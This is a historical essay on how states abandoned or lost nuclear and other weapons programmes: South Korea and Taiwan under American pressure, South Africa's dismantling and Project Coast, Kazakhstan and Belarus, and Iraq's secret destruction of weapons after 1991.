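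In the late summer of 1975 the ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked Seoul to cancel the plant, and Seoul flatly refused. The acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, said that the plant was for study and research, and that Japan was building a reprocessing plant without having ratified the NPT. Sneider replied that South Korea was now putting the Kori II loan at risk. He reported to Washington that the comparison with Japan "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". In October the South Korean ambassador argued to the deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, that the plant was too small for weapons. Ingersoll told him that a year of uninterrupted operation could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the kind that destroyed Nagasaki, and the ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating". On the evening of 23 October Lho told Sneider that the government still could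 not cancel the contract, according to the U.S. Embassy Seoul's *ROKG Rejects Our Representations on Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975).

Seoul had a respectable legal case, since it had ratified the NPT that spring and the IAEA had approved safeguards for the French plant in September. But when a South Korean official offered to open the plant to American inspectors, Myron Kratzer of the State Department answered that the problem was having a plutonium facility in South Korea at all. The United States was asking for more than the rules required, and could do so because Park needed things from it that no treaty entitled him to.

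By November, officials in Washington saw "an element of bluff" in Seoul's position, according to an options paper published by the National Security Archive. As a fallback, they considered a moratorium that would let Park back down without embarrassment. Kissinger chose stronger opposition instead. On 19 December he cabled Sneider to see Park himself and ask whether South Korea would risk its cooperation with the United States for the plant. In the cable, the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), he also told Sneider not to discuss in detail what Seoul might receive in return until it had promised to abandon the plant. The State Department worried that the South Koreans would merely "defer" the purchase while they extracted new American commitments.

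By mid-January Seoul's resistance was weakening. On 14 January the deputy prime minister, Nam Duck-woo, told Sneider that his government had come a "long way" towards reversing itself but needed more time. According to Sneider's report of the meeting, which the State Department (1976) forwarded to Ottawa, Nam's main worry was that Canada might refuse to sign a power reactor agreement, due by 26 January, because of the French plant. Later that month Seoul cancelled the French contract. Yoon (2008), in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons*, reported that South Korean foreign ministry files released that year also date Park's retreat to early 1976 and attribute it to American opposition.

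### The help of France and Canada

Washington courted the French more than it threatened them. A senior French nuclear official had already told the Americans that reprocessing sales made little money, and that France would not object if the deal were cancelled and somebody compensated the company. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and a powerful American computer. However, the French atomic energy commission wanted to export, and Giscard did not want to be seen giving way to Washington. He delayed approval and asked President Ford to get Seoul to cancel.

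In December 1975 the French company told a South Korean nuclear official that Giscard was holding up the project because he doubted its peaceful purpose. Choi and Lee argue that Seoul gave up when it became clear that France would not honour the contract. They also think that Park had for some time been willing to stop and was holding out for better terms, which would make the autumn refusals partly a bargaining tactic. Park seems to have got less than he hoped for, since two rounds of talks in 1976 did not lead to a revision of the nuclear agreement.

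The French and American explanations are compatible. Giscard's doubts grew while he was seeking American technology, and the French, American and Canadian warnings reached Seoul within about six weeks of one another. Nobody can now say which of them would have been enough alone. But Kissinger's advisers had feared that South Korea would go ahead with the plant and buy its reactors from France too, which would have made a threat to the Kori II loan much weaker.

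Canada broke off talks on the research reactor after the Indian test and made NPT membership a condition for selling South Korea a power reactor. Jang's research, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), suggests that Canadian pressure did more than American pressure to make South Korea ratify the treaty. Park approved ratification on 7 March 1975, before Washington had begun to press him hard. But he remained interested in a weapon, and his officials kept negotiating for the French plant.

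### Park's second retreat

Park continued Project 890 even after losing the plant, and suspended it only in December 1976. Hayes and Moon think he did so mainly because the United States had reassured him. The American defence secretary had visited him in August 1975 and agreed with him that their forces could cope with a northern attack without nuclear weapons. A year later, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in a dispute over a poplar tree in the border zone, the United States sent warships and bombers to protect the men who cut the tree down, a much larger show of force than Park had expected.

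American officials had also told Park's government that the programme endangered the alliance, and had threatened to cut off support for its nuclear power stations. Hayes and Moon are probably right to stress reassurance, because it dealt with Park's original fear, but there isn't enough evidence to separate its effect from that of the threats. The CIA also cited the weapons team's poor performance and South Korea's lack of any immediate need for a bomb.

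The reassurance did not last. In January 1977 President Carter ordered American nuclear weapons and an infantry division withdrawn from South Korea, and that September Park's missile developers received permission to resume work. In June 1978 the CIA found no evidence of work on a warhead or of attempts to obtain enrichment or reprocessing, but it did find researchers who believed some activities should continue to keep the nuclear option open. It is uncertain how far Park shared that view. He was assassinated in October 1979, and nobody knows what happened to his papers.

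### Taiwan's repeated attempts

Taiwan's fear began with China's first nuclear test in October 1964. Chiang Kai-shek, who had retreated to the island after losing the Chinese civil war, told American officials that it could be "wiped out in one attack". The officials described him as obsessed with the idea that American forces could not deter such an attack, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Nuclear History*. His science adviser, the physicist Wu Ta-you, was more sceptical of the bomb and helped stop an early effort, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. But Taiwan then acquired a research reactor from Canada, of the kind that South Korea later failed to get. By the time the Americans applied serious pressure in the 1970s, Taiwan had a source of plutonium and scientists who were learning to extract it.

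In September 1976 Chiang's son, Chiang Ching-kuo, who was effectively in charge by then, promised the United States that Taiwan would not develop facilities to reprocess spent fuel. He did so after the IAEA discovered attempts to produce weapons-grade plutonium and enrich uranium, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo’s Nuclear Ambitions* (2016). In 1977, inspectors found signs that Taiwan was trying to use spent fuel from the research reactor outside the agency's controls.

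Washington responded with demands it could check. It imposed extra inspections, insisted that Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities, and asked for the return of separated plutonium it had supplied. It also tried to have the reactor's used fuel sent to America, and offered cooperation on permitted research, partly to keep an eye on the scientists. Even so, the American embassy concluded in 1978 that Taiwan was keeping the weapons "option open", according to the National Security Archive. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) observes that even an ally as dependent as Taiwan tried hard to resist. Chiang's pledge was worth having, but the Americans clearly did not regard it as a substitute for removing the plutonium.

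In the late 1980s Taiwan secretly began work on separating plutonium again. This attempt was harder to detect than South Korea's because Taiwan had its own reactor and trained staff, and so had less need to approach foreign suppliers. The United States relied on a CIA informant, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, who was deputy director of the nuclear research centre at the military's Chungshan Institute. In January 1988 he defected to the United States. Cheung reports in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* that proliferation experts thought the programme was near completion. By March Taiwan's defence minister had disclosed a warrant for Chang's arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Almost three decades later Chang told reporters that he had feared ambitious politicians would use the weapons, according to Focus Taiwan. This is his own account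 of actions that many Taiwanese regarded as treason, but it is at least consistent with the risk he took.

Chiang Ching-kuo died on 13 January 1988, within days of Chang's departure. Barnes & Noble's description of a book on the programme by David Albright and Andrea Stricker places the American intervention just before his death and mentions the danger that a military strongman might take over. Cheung describes pressure on Chiang's successor, Lee Teng-hui, after the death. The two accounts may refer to different steps of the same operation, first Chang's removal and then the demands. Taiwan shut down the research reactor that year. The final shutdown is therefore weak evidence of restraint by Chiang, under whom the work had resumed, and better evidence that American pressure could survive a change of ruler.

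### Sanctions that nobody has to impose

In 2014 the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that cases like these make threats look less effective than they are. The threat of American sanctions, he says, works mainly by deterring dependent states from starting a nuclear weapons programme. A ruler who needs American trade, loans or troops can foresee the penalty and does not start, so nobody imposes sanctions. The rulers who go ahead tend to have little to lose, as in North Korea, and sanctions rarely change their minds, though Libya, which later bargained its way out of sanctions, is a partial exception. A count of only the sanctions that governments actually imposed will therefore include mostly failures and leave out the programmes that the threat prevented.

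Miller dates the credible threat to the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws cutting off aid to countries that imported or exported enrichment and reprocessing technology under certain conditions. This fits the start of both programmes well, since Park and Chiang Kai-shek began them before those laws, when a ruler could reasonably doubt that Washington would punish an anti-communist ally. Park's officials resisted through the autumn of 1975 and gave way once several governments had made the consequences clear.

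Taiwan's revival is harder to explain. Few governments depended more on the United States, and Taiwan's had already been caught in the 1970s, so by Miller's logic it should have been among the last to try again. Deterrence may still have kept the work small and hidden, and the work ended soon after Chang exposed it. But the secrecy also suggests that rulers weigh the chance of discovery as well as the size of the penalty, so a threat does little to deter a ruler who expects to avoid detection.

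Countries that depend on the United States also tend to have its protection, which gives their rulers less reason to want a bomb. If a ruler never starts a programme, the threat of sanctions may have deterred him, or he may simply have felt safe. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, treats security guarantees and the threat of sanctions as reinforcing each other, and Park's retreat in 1976 supports this view. Miller's statistical comparison of countries from 1950 to 2000 is better suited than two case histories to detecting whether the threat of sanctions kept rulers from starting programmes, but it cannot show what those rulers were thinking.

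## Weapons that had lost their purpose in South Africa, Kazakhstan and Belarus

South Africa had no protector that could threaten it as the United States had threatened Park Chung-hee. Its white government shared Park's fear of having to fight alone, but it finished its bombs and gave them up only when it no longer saw a use for them. The leaders of Kazakhstan and Belarus never had much use for theirs. Both countries became independent in December 1991 with Soviet warheads on their territory and no means of firing them.

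### A bomb meant to bring in the Americans

South Africa's programme began as secret research into nuclear explosives for civil engineering, which the minister of mines approved in 1971. The United States was exploring the same idea. Insiders disagree about when this research became a weapons programme. In his *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), de Klerk dated the decision to 1974 and blamed Soviet expansion in southern Africa. The IAEA inspectors' report, *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), gives the same year. But Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons, put the official change at about 1977. Barletta and Ellington (1999), in *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*, also cite officials of Armscor, the state arms company, who dated it to October 1978.

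The date matters because Cuban troops did not build up in neighbouring Angola until 1975. If 1974 is right, the collapse of Portuguese rule in Angola and Mozambique had frightened the government into wanting a bomb before the Cubans came. The later dates make the bomb look more like a response to an army near the border, which reflects better on the people who built it.

Early foreign pressure failed to stop South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. In August 1977 Soviet satellites spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and the Soviet government told the United States, which threatened serious consequences. France threatened to withhold fuel from South Africa's nuclear power station. Prime Minister John Vorster called off the test, and his government promised that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives, but then built them.

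*I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of the attempts to coerce South Africa, explains this by a lack of assurance. The country's leaders believed the threats but did not believe that giving in would end the punishment, because so much of it was for apartheid. Andre Buys, who later led Armscor's working group on nuclear strategy, described the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." Vorster could have signed the NPT and still faced an arms embargo, whereas Park could keep his alliance by giving up one French plant.

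In April 1978 the government adopted a three-stage strategy. At first it would neither confirm nor deny having the bomb. If an enemy threatened South African territory, it would secretly tell the United States or another major power, hoping they would intervene. If they did nothing, it would announce the bomb or test one underground. "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running," said P. W. Botha, who succeeded Vorster that year. According to Stumpf, the planners ruled out using the bomb in battle because they expected massive retaliation.

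The government never went beyond the first stage, though it found even the rumours useful. In May 1981 the foreign minister, Pik Botha, told President Reagan that signing the NPT would end speculation about a South African bomb, and that the speculation was a valuable deterrent. Reagan said this had not occurred to him.

By November 1989 South Africa had six finished devices and parts of a seventh, and IAEA inspectors later confirmed that number. The first was suitable only for an underground demonstration, so at most five were deliverable. Stumpf put the whole programme's cost at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million, over ten years.

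### What had changed by 1989

Arguments against the bomb were circulating inside the government before de Klerk took office. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, describe an unsigned foreign ministry paper of September 1988 that asked who such a weapon could be used against in the "sparsely populated openness of Africa". The bomb had not stopped sanctions or attacks by the African National Congress (ANC), the main black liberation movement. The paper also criticised the plan to reveal the bomb to get American help, arguing that the superpowers might instead take pre-emptive action against South Africa.

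Three months later South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed a settlement. About 50,000 Cuban troops were to leave Angola, and Namibia, which South Africa had ruled for decades, was to become independent. The Soviet Union was also withdrawing its support from the region's wars, which left South Africa without its most dangerous enemy and its best argument for American help.

South Africa's economy was growing at about half the rate of its population, and lenders had called in their loans. The American sanctions law of 1986 covered both apartheid and the bomb, so giving up only the bomb would not have freed the government from it. In September 1989 de Klerk, the new president, told his senior advisers that the country had to give up both to end its isolation. He later listed the fall of the Berlin Wall among his reasons, but the Wall fell two months after that meeting.

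De Klerk met little resistance. Armscor had come to see better prospects in satellites and conventional weapons, and the Atomic Energy Corporation hoped that joining the NPT would help it sell nuclear products abroad. He recalled in an interview with Möser that the changed situation had left potential opponents without their arguments. *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2001) also treats the politics of these organisations as a possible cause, alongside security and outside pressure.

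### Taking the bombs apart in secret

De Klerk gave the written order on 26 February 1990, fifteen days after Nelson Mandela, the ANC's leader, walked out of prison. The engineers could have disabled the arsenal faster by first destroying half of every device. De Klerk chose to have them dismantle one bomb at a time, which left him a shrinking deterrent until the last one was gone. Wynand Mouton, the retired physicist who audited the work, thought the slower pace would also help the staff accept the decision.

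South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. Stumpf says the weapons no longer existed by then, but the IAEA's chronology shows that Armscor did not return the last of the weapons uranium to the Atomic Energy Corporation until 6 September. The safeguards agreement that gave inspectors access took effect ten days later, and no inspector ever saw a complete South African bomb.

The government did not tell the inspectors about the bombs either. It declared its nuclear material in October 1991, but the inventory did not mention a weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Stumpf defends this by arguing that the NPT applies only from the day a state joins. But inspectors had to work out how much enriched uranium the country had produced over two decades, and in 1992 they found discrepancies in their calculations. Other governments began to suspect a hidden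 stockpile.

On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents. They finished on 23 March, having destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents, according to South African History Online. The next day de Klerk gave parliament what he said was a full account of the programme. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), a brief written the day after the speech, interpreted the announcement as a bid to end scrutiny. The ANC welcomed the announcement but would not accept that the government was free of wrongdoing without full details of the weapons and the uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*.

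The inspectors could still reconstruct most of the history, because the enrichment plant's operating records had survived. By September 1993 they had made 22 visits and examined thousands of those records. They compared the uranium sent to Armscor with the uranium returned, and found that all the highly enriched material had come back. They judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant had not made more than South Africa declared. Nobody had recorded how the parts of the first device were destroyed or how much ordinary uranium the programme had used. The surviving records mattered more, because ordinary uranium cannot fuel a bomb of this kind.

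### Why de Klerk gave up the bomb

*White Elephants* (Babbage, 2004) compares three explanations for why South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons: the threat had disappeared, the country wanted to rejoin the Western democracies, and its white rulers feared what a black-majority government would do with the bomb. *Role of moral foundations in the nuclear disarmament of South Africa* (Das, 2022) adds a fourth, the worldwide campaign by political movements inside and outside the country.

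De Klerk and Stumpf both said afterwards that South Africa gave up its bombs because the threat had gone. The timing fits, since the government decided to dismantle them within a year of the Angola settlement. But the foreign ministry paper of September 1988 had called the bomb useless and harmful while the Cubans were still in Angola, so the end of the threat was not the only argument against it. The end of the threat also explains only why South Africa no longer needed the bombs, not why it dismantled them. They were already paid for and stored in a vault, and a cautious general might have kept them in case the Soviets came back.

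The wish to end the country's isolation helps to explain why de Klerk went further. Soon after South Africa joined the NPT, the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions, and South Africa resumed its seat at the IAEA's General Conference after twelve years' absence. Stumpf notes that earlier governments had seen no point in joining without political reform, so de Klerk's plan to end apartheid made joining worthwhile. Yet he hid the arsenal for three years, which is odd if he wanted credit for disarming. One likely reason is white opinion. *Disarming Apartheid*, Möser's history of the programme, describes growing right-wing pressure on the government before it joined the treaty, and admitting to the bomb while giving it up would have given the right another grievance.

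De Klerk never named the ANC as a reason, and Stumpf said he never got the impression that de Klerk feared the ANC would act irresponsibly. This is weak evidence of de Klerk's motives, because a white president negotiating with Mandela could hardly admit that he did not trust black leaders with the bomb. Niel Barnard, the head of intelligence, called the prospect of an ANC bomb an important reason for dismantling the arsenal, and said he had worried about Mandela's closeness to Gaddafi. A foreign ministry memorandum of November 1989 is better evidence than these later accounts, because it was written at the time. It records that the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted South Africa to join the NPT as soon as possible in case the ANC took over.

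The burning of the papers also fits this explanation, but De Klerk's decision to keep the uranium from the bombs for making medical isotopes fits it less well, because it left his successors the hardest part of a weapon to obtain. He may have trusted the inspectors to watch it, or worried less about the ANC than Barnard did. The approaching end of white rule probably determined the timing and the secrecy. But it is hard to believe that the government would have destroyed its only deterrent if Cuban and Soviet forces had still been fighting it in Angola.

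De Klerk was not a personal dictator. He had won his party's leadership only narrowly, and his cabinet approved the dismantling. But the nuclear programme had been less accountable, because the head of government controlled it directly and only the ministers who needed to know had heard of it. So the case is decent evidence that a small, secretive group can give up a finished weapon.

South Africa's case is much weaker evidence about someone like Saddam Hussein. De Klerk was negotiating his way out of power and could expect to live safely afterwards, and he served for two years as Mandela's deputy. A personalist dictator who loses power often loses his freedom or his life, so he may want the bomb more as his grip weakens. He is also unlikely to disarm with a successor in mind, because he does not intend to have one.

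### Project Coast

De Klerk told parliament in 1993 that his decisions also covered chemical and biological weapons, but he gave details only of the nuclear programme. South Africa had joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, yet the army had been running a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, since 1981 under a cardiologist, Wouter Basson. Scientists from the programme's front companies later told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of apartheid, that they had made poisons for killing individual opponents. The programme also worked on crowd-control agents.

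The government did not start winding down Coast until 1993, about three years after it began dismantling the bombs. One reason may be that Coast still had a purpose. The bombs were meant to frighten the superpowers into acting over Angola, and that war had ended, but the security forces were still fighting their enemies at home. Coast was also small, cheap and under the army's control, and de Klerk may not have known everything about it.

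The IAEA verified the end of the nuclear programme, but nobody did the same for Coast. When police arrested Basson on a drugs charge in 1997, they found trunks of Coast documents that should have been destroyed. A court acquitted him of all charges in 2002. South Africa is known for disarming voluntarily because it gave up its nuclear weapons, but the same government was slower and less open about weapons that were easier to hide.

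### The Soviet warheads in Kazakhstan and Belarus

Kazakhstan inherited about 1,400 strategic warheads, mostly on large missiles in silos, and Belarus inherited 81 mobile missiles with one warhead each. Soviet and then Russian troops had taken both countries' short-range weapons to Russia by the spring of 1992. Moscow controlled the launch codes and commanded the officers guarding the missiles, so Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan could not have fired one at an enemy.

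He could perhaps have seized the warheads and had engineers adapt them. Högklint (2025), in *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance*, thinks neighbouring Ukraine could have done this. But it would have taken years, during which Russia might have intervened and Western governments would have withheld aid. Van Wyk and Möser attribute the return of the warheads mainly to a lack of money and other means to control and maintain them.

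Nazarbayev did bargain for a while. Early in 1992 he suggested that Kazakhstan might count as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, because the Soviet Union had tested bombs there before 1967. Soviet testing had also made nuclear weapons deeply unpopular. More than 450 tests at Semipalatinsk, in the north-east, had exposed villagers to fallout, and Nazarbayev had closed the site in August 1991 after mass protests. In May 1992 he agreed to join the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and the last warheads left in April 1995. In return Kazakhstan received American money for dismantling the missiles, economic aid and, like Belarus and Ukraine, written security assurances from the nuclear powers.

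A smaller episode is better evidence of restraint. A factory in eastern Kazakhstan held about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for a couple of dozen bombs, and Kazakhstan did control this material. Nazarbayev's government told the Americans about it and in 1994 let them fly it to Tennessee in exchange for payment. Kazakhstan had no missiles or bomb designers ready to use the uranium, but other governments would have paid for it, and Kazakhstan chose to sell it to the United States, which would take it out of circulation.

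A dictator had little part in Belarus's decision to give up its nuclear missiles. Stanislav Shushkevich, a physicist, led the country as chairman of its parliament until it dismissed him in January 1994. He wanted the missiles gone, partly because they made Belarus a target in any war between Russia and the West. He also had little choice. The Rising Powers Initiative, summarising a book on nuclear reversals, says that Russia forced Belarus to sign a secret agreement in 1992 with a timetable for the missiles' return. Alexander Lukashenko, the only Belarusian leader who became a dictator, won the presidency in 1994 and soon began removing the checks on his power. In 1995 he halted the withdrawal with 18 missiles still in the country. They left in November 1996, and he has since called giving up the weapons a mistake.

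"Dismantlement" overstates what Kazakhstan and Belarus did. A ruler who returns weapons he cannot fire gives up the chance of controlling them one day, which is closer to never starting a programme than to scrapping an arsenal. The two cases are still useful evidence that money and recognition can persuade a new government to forgo that chance, but they don't show what it would take to persuade a ruler who can already fire his weapons to give them up.

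### Russian weapons in Belarus again

In February 2022 Lukashenko held a referendum that removed the constitution's promise to keep Belarus free of nuclear weapons. The following year he and Vladimir Putin announced that Russian tactical nuclear weapons were arriving in Belarus, though Russia kept control of them. Tactical weapons have shorter ranges and are meant for use on or near a battlefield.

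The next missile was the longer-range Oreshnik, a Russian weapon that can carry up to six nuclear warheads. In *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, Lewis (2025) reported that he and two colleagues had used satellite images to find its likely base, a former airfield near Krichev, five kilometres from the Russian border. The missile's range is probably around 3,500 kilometres, so moving it there puts almost no additional cities within reach. Moscow more likely benefits politically, since the deployment ties Belarus closer to Russia and unsettles its western neighbours.

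In November 2026 the Belarusian foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, called the deployment of Russian Oreshnik missiles in Belarus a forced response to military build-ups in the European Union, according to Mironov's report for Russian state television, *В МИД Белоруссии объяснили размещение "Орешника" в республике* (2026). A week later Lukashenko sounded more flexible, telling the French magazine Le Point that he did not rule out the withdrawal of Russia's nuclear-capable missiles if it would help bring peace to Europe, according to *Лукашенко допустил вывод российских ракет с ядерным зарядом из Беларуси* (2026), a report on the Belarusian opposition site Charter 97. He gives up little by offering this, because the missiles belong to Russia and Putin would decide whether they leave.

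## Destroying weapons without proof in Iraq

De Klerk's officials burned their papers, but inspectors had other records to check, while Saddam Hussein left them much less. In the summer of 1991 his men secretly destroyed undeclared weapons without inspectors present and kept no adequate record. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely to disarm it, and found no stockpiles.

### Weapons that Saddam believed in

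Unlike de Klerk, Saddam had used his weapons and thought they worked. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) is the fullest account of his thinking. The group, an American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, interviewed Saddam and his senior officials in captivity. Its findings are usually called the Duelfer report, after its head, Charles Duelfer. Many of the prisoners feared prosecution and tended to blame people who were dead or abroad, so they are least reliable about their own conduct.

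Saddam reportedly believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's massed infantry in the 1980–88 war, and that missile attacks on Tehran had forced Iran to accept a ceasefire. His government revived a germ weapons programme in 1985 and by January 1991 had put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads.

Iraq never had a nuclear weapon. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam decided to spend more on the nuclear programme and told his scientists to avoid foreign help that might give it away, according to Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025). After he invaded Kuwait in August 1990, his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons industries, ordered a crash effort to build a bomb within six months. An American-led coalition began bombing in January 1991 and wrecked the main facilities. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed the programme's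 scientists, wrote in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) that Iraq had been close to a breakthrough. The nuclear programme is a poor example of restraint because a lost war stopped it. Saddam had more choice about his chemical and biological weapons, since he still had them when the fighting ended.

### Why he did not use them in 1991

About a week before the bombing began, Saddam asked his officials whether the germ and chemical warheads were ready. Kamel assured him they were. On a recording the Survey Group recovered, Saddam named Riyadh, Jeddah and all the cities of Israel as targets, and said somebody else might give the order if his men could no longer hear his voice. Iraq then fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, but none carried germ or chemical warheads.

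The usual explanation is a threat from the American secretary of state, James Baker, who met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva that month. Rolf Ekéus, who led the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq, said in Middle East Quarterly's *Dismantling Saddam's Arsenal* that Iraqis had given him the same explanation. They told him Baker had warned that America would answer such weapons with nuclear ones. Ekéus did not know whether this was the only reason.

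The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* summarises a 2010 talk by David Palkki, who helped run an archive of captured Iraqi records. Palkki discussed three common explanations for Saddam's restraint: the nuclear threat, fear that the Americans would decide to overthrow him, and technical trouble. He thought that even together they did not fully explain it. Saddam believed that the Americans might use nuclear weapons whatever he did, and his government had rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad. He had also believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to remove him. If he expected both punishments anyway, the threats gave him less reason to hold back. Palkki still concluded that deterrence had worked, through several factors at once. Golov's *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (2013) went further and gave American and Israeli deterrence only a minimal role in protecting Israel.

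Golov probably goes too far. Saddam could think a nuclear strike possible and still want to avoid making it more likely. His government's conduct in March 1991, when most of Iraq's provinces had revolted, suggests it did worry about the coalition's reaction. Kamel ordered chemical weapons for use against the rebels, and his men dropped sarin from helicopters. They had ruled out mustard agent because it would leave lasting traces that the coalition might find.

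Saddam may also have been saving the weapons for a worse emergency. Iraq later told inspectors that it had dispersed 75 special warheads for use only if someone attacked Baghdad with nuclear weapons. It suited Iraq to tell the UN this, and Saddam set no such condition in the recorded excerpts. But the coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, and Saddam concluded that his weapons had kept it out of Baghdad. When an American interviewer asked him in 2004 why he had not used them, he replied, "Do you think we are mad?" and said that using them would have discredited Iraq's supporters. Concern for his reputation had not stopped him from gassing Iranians, so this explanation deserves less weight than his fear of what the coalition would do next.

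### The order of July 1991

In April 1991 the UN Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq could not freely export oil until it complied. The council created an inspection body, UNSCOM, to cover the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and assigned the nuclear programme to the IAEA.

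Saddam expected the sanctions to last three years at most. Kamel persuaded him to declare only what the inspectors already knew about, and told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration to do the same. Iraq declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons and hid the biological and nuclear programmes. Security men took away truckloads of technical papers, and for a time some nuclear documents travelled back and forth across the country in a railway carriage.

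The inspectors were more thorough than Saddam had expected. In July he ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Pauly quotes a later CIA assessment that Iraq wanted to make its false declarations correct "in a legalistic sense". Once the weapons were gone, Iraq's claim to have none would be true, and nobody would need to learn that it had been false when Iraq made it.

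Saddam still wanted the weapons after the stocks were gone, and he kept the people who could replace them. His secretary recalled him telling scientists to "preserve plans in their minds", and Iraq used a cover story to hide the purpose of Al Hakam, its main germ weapons factory, until 1995. Most of the officials the Survey Group interviewed expected him to start again once sanctions ended, but they mostly inferred this from hints, and the group found no written plan.

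In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had "given them everything" and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. He was evidently including weapons that no inspector had seen him destroy, and he was still hiding Al Hakam and the papers.

### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes the trap Iraq had made for itself. Revealing more about its old programmes would prove that its earlier declarations were lies and make an end to sanctions less likely, but if it revealed nothing, the inspectors could not close their files and sanctions would continue.

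The inspectors' method made Iraq's problem worse. To account for chemical munitions, they tried to add up what Iraq had made or bought, then subtract what it had used and what it could show it had destroyed. A shell that soldiers had blown up in the desert without a record therefore looked the same in the accounts as one hidden in a secret bunker. Iraq could explain the missing munitions only by producing papers that would expose more of its lies.

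Another reason, according to the Survey Group, was that Saddam wanted some doubt to remain. He regarded Iran as his main enemy and thought it was more cautious because the UN had not reached a firm conclusion. In captivity he compared inspections to a blow on a warrior's wrist, which can disable a strong arm. His cousin Ali Hasan al-Majid said that Saddam wanted to avoid looking weak, and a former minister blamed his ego. After the revolts of 1991, Saddam also had reason to worry about looking weak at home.

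Pauly searched the captured records for evidence that Saddam was bluffing about having weapons to deter Iran, and found nothing new. Officials who described the bluff to the Survey Group also admitted that Saddam had never openly discussed it as a policy. His government repeatedly denied having such weapons, which would have weakened the bluff. Fear of Iran probably made Saddam more willing to tolerate doubt about whether he had them, but he had created most of that doubt in 1991 to get past the inspectors without confessing.

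### Subordinates who could not prove it for him

Even when Saddam wanted to cooperate, the way he governed made it difficult. He gave sensitive orders by word of mouth, kept his agencies from sharing information, and punished disobedience brutally. In 1991 Kamel had planned to have scientists hide evidence of the germ weapons in their homes. By 1996 the government made scientists promise to hand over any such papers and threatened to execute those who did not. A scientist who still had some could reasonably fear both keeping them and handing them over.

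Officials also kept following old orders. In early 2003 the vice-president, Taha Yasin Ramadan, spoke for three hours to weapons-industry staff to convince them that Saddam had stopped withholding information. Factory managers were still obstructing inspectors because they thought Saddam wanted them to.

Saddam may not have been sure what his subordinates were doing. In 2001 he asked Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister for the weapons industries, "Do you have any programs going on that I don't know about?" Huwaysh said no and assumed the question was a test. The following year, when President George W. Bush threatened Iraq over its weapons, Huwaysh began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden weapons from him.

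Braut-Hegghammer treats these as principal-agent problems, in which a ruler cannot see what his agents are doing and they cannot be sure what he wants. Pauly thinks this blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. In his view, the United States also failed to convince Saddam that honesty would end the punishment. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* found the same failure in the pressure on South Africa. Pauly's argument is stronger for the later 1990s than for 1991. He himself rates the promise of relief in 1991 as credible, but Saddam still lied, partly because Aziz feared a confession would give the Americans an excuse to attack.

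### Kamel's defection

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan. The month before, Iraq had admitted making biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. Now its leaders had to guess what he would tell the UN. A colonel in Saddam's guard spent nearly two days burning the hidden weapons papers and had destroyed about a quarter of them when new orders came. He took the rest by night to Kamel's chicken farm, and the government invited Ekéus to see what Kamel had supposedly been hiding. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to suggest they had been there for years.

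Iraq also admitted that its germ weapons programme had been much larger than it had declared. These disclosures were some of its most useful, but they ruined its credibility. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq's highest leaders had directed the deception, and it began planning inspections to find documents rather than weapons. This led the Iraqis to believe that cooperation brought more searches and longer sanctions.

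Ekéus and two colleagues questioned Kamel in Amman on 22 August. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), Kamel said he had ordered the destruction of all the chemical weapons and that "nothing remained" of the biological ones. Iraq had kept blueprints, computer disks and two missile launchers, which he called a first step back to production. His testimony was open to doubt because he had organised much of the concealment and denied the crash nuclear effort that Iraq had already admitted. But the Survey Group's search later supported his main claim, that the weapons had been destroyed. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam apparently promised him a pardon, and members of his own clan killed him.

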